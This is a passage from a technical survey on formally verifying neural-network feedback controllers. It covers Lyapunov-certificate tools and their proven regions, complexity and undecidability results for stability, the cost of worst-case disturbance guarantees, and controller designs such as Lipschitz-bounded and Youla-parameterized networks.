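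The two-stage method excludes a small sublevel set, V ≤ c₁, and guarantees that every run starting with V ≤ c₂ enters this set in finite time and never leaves it. The excluded set takes up less than 0.1% of the region's volume in every system the group measured. In several dimensions, however, a set with little volume can still be fairly wide. The cart-pole has four dimensions, and its excluded set takes up 0.003% of the volume. If that set has the same shape as the region, it is about 7% as wide.

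It is possible to close the gap with a second certificate. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use a solver outside a ball of radius σ and a linear approximation of the closed loop inside it. Close to the target, a quadratic function zᵀPz of the state z falls along every run. This holds out to a radius r = λ/K, where λ measures how strongly the linear part makes the function fall and K bounds the effect of the loop's curvature. The two proofs join up if

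σ < r·√(p_min/p_max)

where p_min and p_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. The square root allows for the fact that the function's level sets are ellipsoids and not balls. The weak point is K, because Hu and colleagues take the largest curvature among densely sampled states. A sharper bend between the samples could make the radius too large, so this step is not strictly a proof.

### Checking V piece by piece

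Another approach is to choose a V that is easier to check. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a ReLU network for V, so V consists of linear pieces with flat sides. A program lists every piece and checks each separately.

The program finds the pieces by starting in one and crossing its sides into neighbouring pieces. Each side is a place where a neuron switches on or off. Each further layer of the network cuts these pieces into smaller ones. The cuts inside one piece do not affect those inside another, so many processor cores can work on different pieces at the same time.

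The program can confirm that V is positive by checking only the corners, because a linear function on a flat-sided piece is lowest at a corner. The target must be a corner, since V could not have its only minimum inside a linear piece. The program uses branch-and-bound on ∇V·f to check that V falls. The gradient ∇V is constant within a piece, so only f, the motion of the plant and its controller, needs approximate bounds. These bounds are tight enough for the excluded box to extend only 0.000001 from the target in each direction. Yarbrough and colleagues put the equivalent figure for three rival methods at between 0.0001 and 0.1.

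The program also returns a violation from every piece that fails, while other verifiers stop at the first one. For an early candidate V for the Lorenz equations, a three-state model from weather research, it found 221 violations in 12 seconds, all of which can be used in the next round of training.

Hyperlyve's largest system with a neural controller was a two-joint robot arm with four state variables. The controller has four layers of 64 neurons. Training V and proving the conditions took 53 minutes on a 64-core processor, including 143 seconds for the final check. Given the same V and a GPU, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools of VNN-COMP 2026, did not finish the check within an hour. Hyperlyve's advantage is smaller or absent on easier problems. For the Lorenz equations, Vibecheck checked the final V in 8.4 seconds, while Hyperlyve took 11.7. Hyperlyve also handled a system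 with ten state variables, an epidemic model with no controller.

Yarbrough and colleagues claim convergence from the whole box, but their tests do not check that runs stay inside it. The arm's box allows each angle and each velocity to range from −π/8 to π/8. If a joint starts at its upper angle limit with a positive velocity, the arm leaves the box at once, and nothing has been proved about V outside. One of their other test systems is

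rate of x₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, rate of x₂ = −x₂

with a box from −10 to 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before the run returns. It does return, but we know this from a separate mathematical proof that the system is stable from every start. In the epidemic model, infection levels cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so the claim about the whole box holds. For the arm, the tests support convergence only from sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box, and Yarbrough and colleagues do not report the size of these sets.

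### Certified regions and simulated runs

The table gives the time for the final check in each paper's main examples with neural controllers. The exclusions described above apply to the states near the target.

| System | State variables in the proof | Method | What the check established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | Yang and colleagues | V falls, runs stay in S | 94 s |
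| Planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | Yang and colleagues | V falls, runs stay in S | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | Yang and colleagues | V falls, runs stay in S | 8.9 h |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | Two-stage | V falls, runs stay in S | 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Two-stage | V falls, runs stay in S | 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Two-stage | Runs stay where V ≤ 0.2 | 58 h |
| Pendulum | 2 | Hyperlyve | V falls in the box | 6.5 s |
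| Robot arm | 4 | Hyperlyve | V falls in the box | 143 s |

Yang and colleagues' proofs reach higher dimensions partly because they work in discrete time. A continuous-time check has to bound products of ∇V and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds fit products poorly. Their regions are also much smaller. Li and colleagues trained controllers with both methods and estimated the volume of each region:

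| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Two-stage | Evidence for the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass pushed along a line | 2 | 18 | 303 | proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 217 | 1,169 | proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.3 | 6.6 million | search found no violation |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no result | 1.2 billion | simulated runs |

The two-stage paper's headline result is a region for the planar quadrotor that is 150,000 times larger than the previous best, but this region is unproven. The 58-hour computation proved only that runs starting with V ≤ 0.2 stay in that set, not that they reach the target. The proven regions are about 2 to 6 times larger than those of the best earlier method for the systems with two state variables, and about 330 times larger for the cart-pole.

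A larger volume is not always more useful, because extreme states count equally toward it with those that a machine reaches every day. For a pendulum with a strong motor, the training box grew to 30 radians and 120 radians per second (about 19 turns per second) in each direction.

Simulations show that the certified regions are smaller than the true regions of attraction, but not by how much, and none of the papers maps a true region for comparison. Yang and colleagues' pendulum also stabilized from many starting states outside its certified region. Their lidar quadrotor recovered from an estimation error of 0.5 in one variable, although the box used in the proof allows only 0.05.

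For the quadrotor in three dimensions, more than a million simulated runs from the estimated region all converged, but a longer search found states where V rises. These states rule out V as a certificate on that region, but they do not show that the controller fails, because V can rise briefly during a run that later converges. None of the three groups reports a test on hardware.

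## Limits set by theory: hard problems, undecidable problems and the price of the worst case

Verifiers often run out of time or return "unknown", and better software will settle some of those cases. Other limits apply to every possible verifier, because some problems are hard for any algorithm and others can't be solved by one. Requiring a guarantee against the worst case also has drawbacks that a faster computer wouldn't remove.

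### Why checking a ReLU network is hard

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if one can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r". One assignment can be checked quickly, but k variables have 2ᵏ assignments. A problem is NP-hard if a method that solves it quickly would give a way to solve every problem in NP quickly, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. Nobody knows whether any NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question.

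Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a question about a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. The clause "p or q or not r" becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + 1 − r))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the inner sum is at least 1, so the neuron outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. The network adds up the y's, so with n clauses its output can reach n only if some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that always determined quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

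The argument needs inputs of exactly 0 or 1, while a verifier's input set allows everything in between. The formula Katz and colleagues give to exclude the values in between fails as printed because it allows 0.5. One extra neuron per input fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends, so requiring it to be zero excludes all other values. The original proof also left out a bound on how many digits a violating input might need, which matters because a proof of "yes" must be short enough to check quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies that bound. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer.

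NP-hardness concerns the worst network of each size, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues checked collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off per network. They still proved several properties because they could leave many of the neurons out of the search.

The number of inputs matters too. In a single layer with two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 64 lines cut the plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With four inputs, the limit is 679,121. Both are far below 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, the number of on/off combinations of 64 neurons. In the 3-SAT construction, the number of inputs grows with the formula, but a pendulum has two state variables regardless of the size of its network.

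### Checking a Lyapunov function

One state where V does not fall is enough to refute the claim that V falls everywhere in a box. Problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly, given such a counterexample, form the class co-NP. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a piecewise-linear Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in that class.

Their proof starts from a result by Murty and Kabadi. It is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function reaches zero or more anywhere in a flat-sided region. To see the connection, take

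V = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₚ|

The function V(x) = |x₁| + … + |xₚ| is a ReLU network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Where all the x's are positive, every component of its gradient is 1, so V decreases exactly where the sum of the plant's velocities, f₁ + … + fₚ, is negative. If the f's are quadratic, checking this is Murty and Kabadi's problem. The check is therefore hard even on a single linear piece of V, and the difficulty comes from the plant's curvature. The claim that a refutation is always quick to check is less secure, because it assumes that the plant's equations can be evaluated exactly, which may not be possible if they contain sines or exponentials.

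Checking that V is positive is also co-NP-complete, but it is easy given a list of the corners of every piece. The remaining difficulty is the length of the list. For one network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, the group's program listed 6.4 million pieces in just under 16 minutes.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone does not establish how slow the best method must be. To get firmer lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. The encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis*, written before the refutation, defines it as the claim that 3-SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time, meaning 2 to the power δn for some fixed δ above zero, where n is the number of variables. Many claims that an algorithm is the best possible, or nearly so, depended on it. The clause construction extended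 the bound to networks, because a verifier that ran in less than exponential time in the size of the network would have given a 3-SAT method that the hypothesis ruled out.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, a result that Aaronson (2026) mentions among that month's news in *Podcast about the Topic*. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including this one for network verification, might still be true, but it no longer supports them.

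Network verification would remain NP-hard even if the exponential time hypothesis were false, because the reduction from 3-SAT does not depend on it. Refuting the hypothesis would not by itself settle P versus NP either, since a running time such as 2^(n^0.9) eventually falls below 2^(δn) for every δ > 0 but still grows faster than any power of n.

A faster 3-SAT method does not automatically give a faster verifier, because one would first have to translate the network question into 3-SAT, and the translation may make it larger. Suppose N neurons became N² variables. A method that takes 2^(m^0.9) steps on m variables would then take 2^(N^1.8) steps, which is slower than trying all 2^N combinations of neurons.

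### Stability over unlimited time is undecidable

If the plant is piecewise linear, T steps of the closed loop are equivalent to one large ReLU network made of T copies of the controller and plant in sequence. A complete verifier will therefore finish when the number of steps is fixed, though it may be slow. If the number of steps is unbounded, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can always stop and give the right answer.

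Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved this for systems of the form

next x = clip(Ax)

where x is a list of numbers, A is a matrix of fractions and clip limits each number to between −1 and 1. They asked whether the system is globally asymptotically stable, so that every run converges to zero and runs that start close to zero stay close.

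Their proof builds a computer inside the system. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One can store the symbols on one side of its reading head as the digits of a number. With two symbols, 0 and 1, write the digits in base 4 and use only the digits 0 and 2. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes

2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125

The first symbol is 1 if the number is at least 0.5, and 0 if it is well below 0.5. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 removes that symbol, which here gives 0.125, the code for 0, 1. Dividing by 4 and adding 0 or 0.5 adds a symbol. A second number holds the other side of the tape. Every step of the machine is then a linear formula that depends on which range the numbers are in, and clipped linear functions can reproduce such formulas.

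Because these systems can simulate Turing machines, no algorithm can predict a single run in general, just as none can decide in general whether a computer program will halt. Stability concerns all runs, including those from states that encode no tape. Blondel and colleagues therefore used Hooper's stronger theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration. They used it to show that no algorithm can decide whether a continuous piecewise-linear system has a run that stays in a given hyperplane forever, and then derived the stability result from that.

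Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extended the result to learned controllers in a few lines. He wrote the clip function as two ReLUs, using the formula from the one-state example, and let the network output the whole next state. The stability of a linear plant with a ReLU controller is therefore undecidable. The plant in this construction has no dynamics of its own, so all the difficulty comes from the network.

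Conventional controllers have the same problem. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving a small optimisation problem. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, takes the plant next x = 2Ax + u and a controller that looks one step ahead. It minimises |u|² + |z|², where z is the next state, with every component of z between −1 and 1. Since u = z − 2Ax,

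|z − 2Ax|² + |z|² = 2|z − Ax|² + 2|Ax|²

The best z is the allowed point closest to Ax, which is clip(Ax), so the closed loop is exactly the undecidable system. The problem remains undecidable even if the starting states are limited to the box. In a separate construction, Löfberg shows that three state variables and six inputs are enough for undecidability.

Stability can be undecidable for smooth plants too. In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide stability for systems whose equations are polynomials. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide Lyapunov stability, which requires only that runs starting close to the target stay close. He found the proof with the help of AI systems and checked the main theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The construction runs a simple computer with a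 budget of steps and restarts it with a larger budget whenever it runs out. Each restart adds to the growth of the state. The system is stable if the program halts, because the number of restarts is then limited; otherwise the growth has no limit. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, then proved the same for global asymptotic stability, for polynomials of every degree from three upwards, provided that there are enough variables.

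### What a verifier can still do

Stability can be proved for particular systems even though the general problem is undecidable. For next x = clip(Ax), Blondel and colleagues give a procedure that eventually confirms every stable case. It first checks that the system is stable close to zero, which is easy. It then computes the set of states reachable from the whole box after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when this set lies strictly inside the box. From then on no state is clipped, so the system behaves linearly and converges. If the system is unstable, this computation never stops, so even after a year the user could not tell an unstable system from a stable one that needs more time.

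A matching search for instability would settle the question, but none can exist. One can search for cycles, since a cycle away from zero proves that the system is unstable, but Blondel and colleagues show that some unstable systems have no such cycle.

Their result also implies that, for infinitely many values of n, there is a system with n state variables in which every run reaches exactly zero but some runs need more than 2ⁿ steps. The same holds with any other computable function in place of 2ⁿ. So no general formula gives the number of steps a tester must simulate before concluding that a run will never reach zero. Nor can one calculate in advance how large a certificate a stable system might need. Otherwise, one could try every certificate up to that size and declare the system unstable if none worked, which would decide stability and contradict their result.

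Restricting the system can make the problem decidable. If A is symmetric, an algorithm can decide the stability of clip(Ax). *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) shows that allowing a small numerical tolerance is not enough by itself for questions with no bound on time and space.

### A stable system with no polynomial certificate

Even when a system is stable, a verifier may be looking for the wrong kind of certificate. Many methods search for a V that is a polynomial, because computers can check polynomial inequalities relatively well. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a simple system that defeats all of them:

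rate of x = −x + xy, rate of y = −y

This is one of the systems on which Yarbrough and colleagues tested their program. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, give a certificate for it that uses a logarithm:

V = log(1 + x²) + y²

Along a run, V changes at the rate −2(y² − sy + s), where s = x²/(1 + x²) is always between 0 and 1. The bracket equals (y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4), which is positive everywhere except at the target, so V falls everywhere else.

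To see why no polynomial works, start a run at x = k, y = k. After a time of ln k, y has fallen to 1 and x has risen to e^(k−1). Between these two points, a polynomial V would have to fall. At the starting points it grows no faster than a power of k, but at the later points it grows exponentially, because V must depend on x. For large enough k, V has therefore risen. (If V happens not to depend on x at y = 1, the same argument works at another value of y.)

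The problem arises only far from the target. Close to it, a quadratic V works. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem by Peet that polynomial certificates exist on bounded sets if runs near the target converge exponentially. Yarbrough and colleagues trained a network with two layers of eight neurons as V for the box from −10 to 10. Training and checking took 8.3 seconds.

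Ahmadi and El Khadir constructed a stable system of degree seven that has no polynomial certificate, even for states close to the target. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) proposed that stable systems always have polynomial certificates if every term in their equations has the same degree. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) presents a counterexample with two variables. A failed search for a polynomial V is therefore weak evidence that a system is unstable.

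### What protection against disturbances costs

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power has to be told which disturbances to consider. The one-state example shows how much depends on this choice. Let the disturbance w take any value from −W to W at every step:

next x = a·x − clip(x) + w, with a between 1 and 2

Suppose we want an interval from −r to r that no run can leave. If r is at least 1, the most dangerous state is x = r with a push of w = W, which leads to a·r − 1 + W. This must be at most r, so

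r ≤ (1 − W)/(a − 1)

The right-hand side is at least 1 only if W ≤ 2 − a. If r < 1, the controller cancels x in full, so the worst next state is (a − 1)r + W. This is at most r only if r ≥ W/(2 − a), which requires W < 2 − a because r < 1. No such interval exists if W > 2 − a.

When a = 1.2, the threshold is 0.8. Runs that start strictly inside the largest interval also move toward the target until they are within about W/0.8 of it, but continued pushes can keep them from getting closer.

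| Largest push W | Largest provable interval | Runs end up within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (endpoints excluded for convergence) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| above 0.8 | none | no limit |

For W above 0.8 the guarantee is false, so a better verifier could not prove it. With a steady push of 0.85, a run that starts at the target moves to 0.85, 1.02 and 1.07, and then grows without bound. The rule u = −clip(1.2x), which cancels the state completely when the actuator's limit allows, can handle slightly larger pushes, with W up to 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Beyond that, no controller with this actuator can keep the state bounded against every sequence of pushes.

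The limit (1 − W)/(a − 1) is the same as for a plant with no disturbance and an actuator that can supply only 1 − W. The proof therefore reserves part of the actuator's strength, half of it at W = 0.5, for the worst disturbance, whether or not that disturbance occurs.

### Choosing the set

Engineers can base W on measurements, physical limits or both. Suppose that 99% of recorded pushes are below 0.1, the largest on record is 0.3 and the largest physically possible is 0.9. Choosing W = 0.1 gives an interval of 4.5, but if the pushes are independent, 63% of runs of 100 steps will include at least one push outside the set. Choosing W = 0.3 covers every recorded push and gives 3.5, but doesn't allow for a stronger one. Choosing W = 0.5 adds a margin and gives 2.5, while W = 0.9 covers every physically possible push but gives no guarantee.

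A larger set also reduces performance if the operator wants the proof to keep applying. At W = 0.5, the machine must stay within 2.5 of its target, even on calm days when 4.5 would have been safe.

None of these numbers is a probability. Take W = 0.5 and a start of 3, just outside the provable interval. If the push is a steady 0.5, the state passes 5 at the ninth step and never returns. Now suppose instead that each push is drawn independently and evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The run escapes only if

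w₁/1.2 + w₂/1.2² + w₃/1.2³ + … > 2

This sum can be at most 2.5, so escape is possible, but only if almost every push is strong and in the same direction. A standard bound on sums of independent variables puts the probability of escape below 1 in 30,000. Both environments have the same W, so a worst-case verifier gives the same answer for both.

Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) argue in *L1-DRAC* that worst-case analysis gives overly conservative results because it discards everything known about a disturbance's distribution except its range. Probabilistic guarantees can be less conservative, but they depend on the assumed distribution being right. In the example, the figure of 1 in 30,000 depends on the pushes being independent, and a steady wind would break that assumption while staying within the range. As a compromise, Gahlawat and colleagues propose a guarantee that the true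 distribution of states stays within a stated distance of the predicted one.

### Optimal on average, with no margin

Ignoring the worst case also has risks. By the 1970s, engineers had a well-developed theory of LQG control, which finds the controller with the lowest average cost for a linear plant with random noise. Like reinforcement learning, it optimizes an average. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed that LQG design guarantees no minimum tolerance for error in the plant model.

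Doyle's example is an unstable plant with two state variables:

rate of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + noise, rate of x₂ = x₂ + u + noise

The controller measures only x₁, with some error, and has to estimate the rest. The optimal design has two gains. One, f, sets how strongly the controller acts on its estimate, and the other, d, sets how strongly it corrects the estimate after each measurement. Now let the actuator deliver m times the commanded action. The closed loop can be stable only if

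1 + (1 − m)·f·d > 0

If the designer penalises deviations heavily and expects strong noise, both gains can be 10. The loop then becomes unstable when m exceeds 1.01, meaning the actuator is just over 1% too strong. Heavier penalties and stronger noise increase the gains further, and the margin can become arbitrarily small. With the same gain f = 10 and exact measurements of both variables, the loop would be stable for every m above 0.2. The controller is optimal for the model in both cases, but adding the estimator removes nearly all of its tolerance for error in the actuator's strength.

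Robust control, which grew rapidly in the following decade, deals with this by designing for a whole set of plants, such as every m from 0.8 to 1.25. This brings back the problem of choosing the set. Researchers in the field, Doyle among them, replied to the charge of conservatism that much of it comes from describing the uncertainty too crudely. Consider this closed loop:

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 10x₂, next x₂ = 0.5x₂

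If all four coefficients are uncertain, an error of 0.025 in the zero that represents the effect of x₁ on x₂ is enough to stop the loop from converging. But if the physical layout rules out that effect and only the two coefficients of 0.5 are uncertain, the loop tolerates any error below 0.5 in each. Engineers call this restriction on where errors can occur structured uncertainty, and here it makes the tolerance 20 times larger.

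Structure helps in the one-state example too. Suppose the disturbance is a modelling error of at most 10% of x, so that it never exceeds 0.333 within 3.33 of the target. A verifier that treats it as an arbitrary push of up to that size can prove that runs stay within 3.33 of the target and end up within about 0.42 of it. If the verifier uses the 10% bound instead, it can prove that runs converge to the target, because the error shrinks with the state.

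A more detailed description can make the computation harder. In *NP-hardness of some linear control design problems*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a family of matrices contains a stable one when each entry may lie anywhere in its own interval. Finding a stabilising controller for a linear plant is therefore also NP-hard if the controller's gains must stay within given limits, even with no neural network in the loop.

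## Controllers designed to be provable, and what they give up

A verifier normally has to work with the controller it is given, but designers can choose a type of controller that makes the proof easier. This is commonly assumed to reduce expressiveness, because a restricted network can represent fewer control laws.

That assumption mixes up three problems. A restricted class may not contain the control law the task needs, may contain it only in a form about which a given verifier can prove little, or may contain a provable version that training fails to find. The first problem is often smaller than it looks, but it is unavoidable for some plants and whenever the model is uncertain.

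### Limiting how sharply the controller reacts

The simplest restriction is a Lipschitz bound, a number γ such that

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ γ·|x − y| for all states x and y

With a single input, this means the controller's graph is never steeper than γ. A small γ limits how much a sensor error can change the action.

In the one-state example, let the controller be u = −clip(kx), so that its slope near the target is k. Each step then multiplies a small state by 1.2 − k. If γ is 0.2 or less, no controller within the bound can stabilise the plant, because the action is too weak to stop the state from growing. For any k above 0.2 and up to 1.2, the region of attraction remains the interval from −5 to 5. The bound therefore slows convergence here but does not shrink the region. The table also shows how far from the target the state can end up if every sensor reading is off by up to a small amount e.

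| Slope k | Factor per step | Steps from 0.1 to 0.001 | Largest lasting deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 44 | 3e |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 1.5e |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.25e |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2e |
| 2 | −0.8 | 21 | 10e |

The gentlest controller is not the most robust. With k = 0.3, the controller corrects too weakly to hold the unstable plant close to the target, and with k = 2 it overcorrects each error. A Lipschitz bound is an open-loop property, so it does not by itself guarantee a stable closed loop.

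Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, measured how much performance a smoothness limit gives up in reinforcement learning. Their first task was to swing a pendulum upright. An unrestricted network scored −153 and a network with γ = 4 scored −157, although the best policy for this task switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so a smoothness limit should hurt performance. With measurements delayed by a tenth of a second, the restricted network could still hold the pendulum up, but the unrestricted one could not. Performance did suffer with γ = 3, which fits the pattern in the table above.

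The second task was the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21. Pong has no physical plant, but the results show that how a designer enforces the bound can matter more than the bound itself. The last column gives the size, on one measure, of the smallest change to the image that made the policy lose.

| Type of network | Bound γ | Steepest slope found | Score | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
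| Unrestricted | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |

Spectral normalization limits how much each layer's weights can stretch their input, and multiplies these limits to get a bound for the whole network. The product can be far too high. In the network for clip(x), each of the two layers can stretch its input by √2, so the product is 2, but the slope of clip never exceeds 1. If a designer requires every layer to have a stretch of at most 1, a network with one hidden layer can produce this shape only with half the slope. Yet the same function also has a form with two hidden layers that obeys the limit:

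clip(x) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + 1))

Sandwich layers avoid much of the loss in performance by bounding a block of weights, neurons and further weights as a whole. At γ = 20 both types of network obey the same formal limit, but the spectrally normalized network loses almost every point, while the Sandwich network matches the unrestricted one. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from the method of enforcing the limit rather than the limit itself. Some of it may be due to slow training, which Barbara and colleagues observed with spectral normalization. They also suspect that the networks with γ = 5 had not finished training.

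A Lipschitz bound does not reduce normal performance if it is loose enough to admit the best controller. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) reports an experiment in which a network imitates an optimal linear controller. The loss in normal performance shrinks as the bound rises, and disappears above about 0.51. Sensitivity to perturbations rises over the same range.

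### Plants that no continuous controller can stabilise

For some plants, no continuous control law solves the control problem. Standard neural networks are continuous, so more training or more neurons will not help.

The classic example is the nonholonomic integrator, a simplified model of a vehicle that cannot slide sideways:

rate of x₁ = u₁, rate of x₂ = u₂, rate of x₃ = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁

The system can be steered to any state. Moving (x₁, x₂) once around a closed loop returns both to their starting values and changes x₃ by twice the enclosed area, much as a driver shifts a car sideways into a parking space by moving back and forth. But no continuous control rule that depends only on the current state can make the target x = 0 asymptotically stable.

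Roger Brockett proved this in 1983. According to *A Dynamical Systems view of Feedback Synthesis* (2026), Brockett's condition is that if such a rule exists, then states near the target and actions near zero must produce every sufficiently small velocity. The reason is that a weak steady push on a stable closed loop moves its resting point only slightly. (In the one-state example, a push of w moves the resting point from 0 to 1.25w.) At the new resting point, the plant's own velocity exactly cancels the push. If the vehicle is pushed weakly in the x₃ direction, it can rest only when u₁ = u₂ = 0, but then its own velocity in x₃ is zero and cannot cancel the push.

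A natural controller to try uses a bowl-shaped function with its minimum at the target and always moves the vehicle downhill as fast as the two actions allow. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) points out that every point on the x₃ axis is then a resting point, so the vehicle can stop there without reaching the target.

*Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) extends the condition from single points to sets such as a solid ball, so a continuous rule cannot make even a small ball around the target asymptotically stable. This matters because stability proofs for networks often leave out a neighbourhood of the target. Giving the controller a memory that must also settle does not help either, because the memory adds variables but no new way to move x₃. *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions*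 (2022) gives a version of the condition for discrete-time plants.

Kappos (2022), in *Topological Necessary Conditions for Control Dynamics*, notes that discontinuous feedback easily stabilises many systems that continuous feedback cannot. A designer who insists on a Lipschitz bound gives up discontinuous feedback. Brockett's condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a plant that satisfies it may still have no continuous stabilising controller.

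### Controllers that react to surprises

Ordinary training does not guarantee a stable controller, even where stabilising networks exist. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) describes networks that imitated an optimal controller with high test accuracy but failed to stabilise the plant even close to its target. The paper also proposes network designs that always stabilise the plant near the target and can still approximate the optimal controller.

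A construction from the 1970s, the Youla parameterization, achieves much more for linear plants. Suppose that the plant is

next x = Ax + Bu + w, with measurement y = Cx + v

where A, B and C are known matrices, w is a disturbance and v is sensor noise. The designer first needs an ordinary linear controller that stabilises the plant. One exists if the actuators can influence every unstable part of the plant and the sensors can reveal it. This controller runs a copy of the model, which keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and predicts each measurement. The difference between measurement and prediction is the surprise, s = y − Cx̂. The full controller is

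u = −Kx̂ + Q(s)

where K is the gain of the linear controller and Q is the learned part, which may have a memory. The only requirements are that Q has a Lipschitz bound and is contracting, meaning that any two of its runs with the same inputs approach each other at an exponential rate.

The method works because the plant and the model receive the same action u, so subtracting the prediction from the measurement cancels the action's effect. The difference, called the surprise, depends only on disturbances, noise and the initial estimation error. Whatever Q does, its output never affects its input, so it cannot cause an instability.

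The one-state plant shows this if we remove the actuator limit and measure x exactly. With the basic controller u = −x, the surprise at each step is the last disturbance. Adding Q = −0.2s turns the controller into u = −1.2x, which cancels the state in one step. With Q = −100s, a single push of 0.1 takes the state to 0.1 and then to −9.98. The state then shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step, so the controller is stable despite performing terribly. If the same gain of 100 acted directly on the state, it would multiply the state by −99.8 at every step.

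Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, proved that for such a system, every controller, linear or not, that makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz can be written in this form. For Q they used a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a network with memory built to be contracting and Lipschitz for every choice of weights, so ordinary training methods apply. They also proved that a large enough REN can approximate any allowed Q as closely as desired, as long as the inputs to Q stay within a fixed range.

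The theorem assumes an exact linear model and actuators without limits. If actions are limited to between −1 and 1, two runs of the one-state plant whose states are more than 10 apart always move further apart, whatever the controller does. No closed loop with this actuator is therefore contracting over all states, so the theorem provides no guarantee in this case.

If the model is wrong, guaranteeing stability again means a real loss of expressiveness. Suppose the designer believes a = 1.2 but the true value is 1.3. The surprise now contains a tenth of the previous state, which depends on earlier actions, so Q is again inside a feedback loop. With Q = −100s, the state grows more than threefold per step. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability when the gains around a loop multiply to less than 1. If a could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, the theorem guarantees stability for every contracting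 Q with a Lipschitz bound below 7. This limit is stricter than necessary for some controllers, such as Q = −8s, which it excludes even though that controller is stable for every a in the range.

Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, extended the theory to nonlinear plants. If the model is exact and the controller measures the whole state, the form again covers all and only the controllers with a contracting, Lipschitz closed loop, provided that the basic controller already achieves this. If the plant is nonlinear and the controller has to estimate the state, contraction can fail. Their counterexample is

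next x = 0.5·|x| + u + w

with a basic controller that does nothing and a Q that is zero for small surprises and has a slope of −5 for larger ones. Under a constant disturbance of 2, runs from two different starts stay bounded but never come together. The absolute value spoils the cancellation, so the surprise depends on the action.

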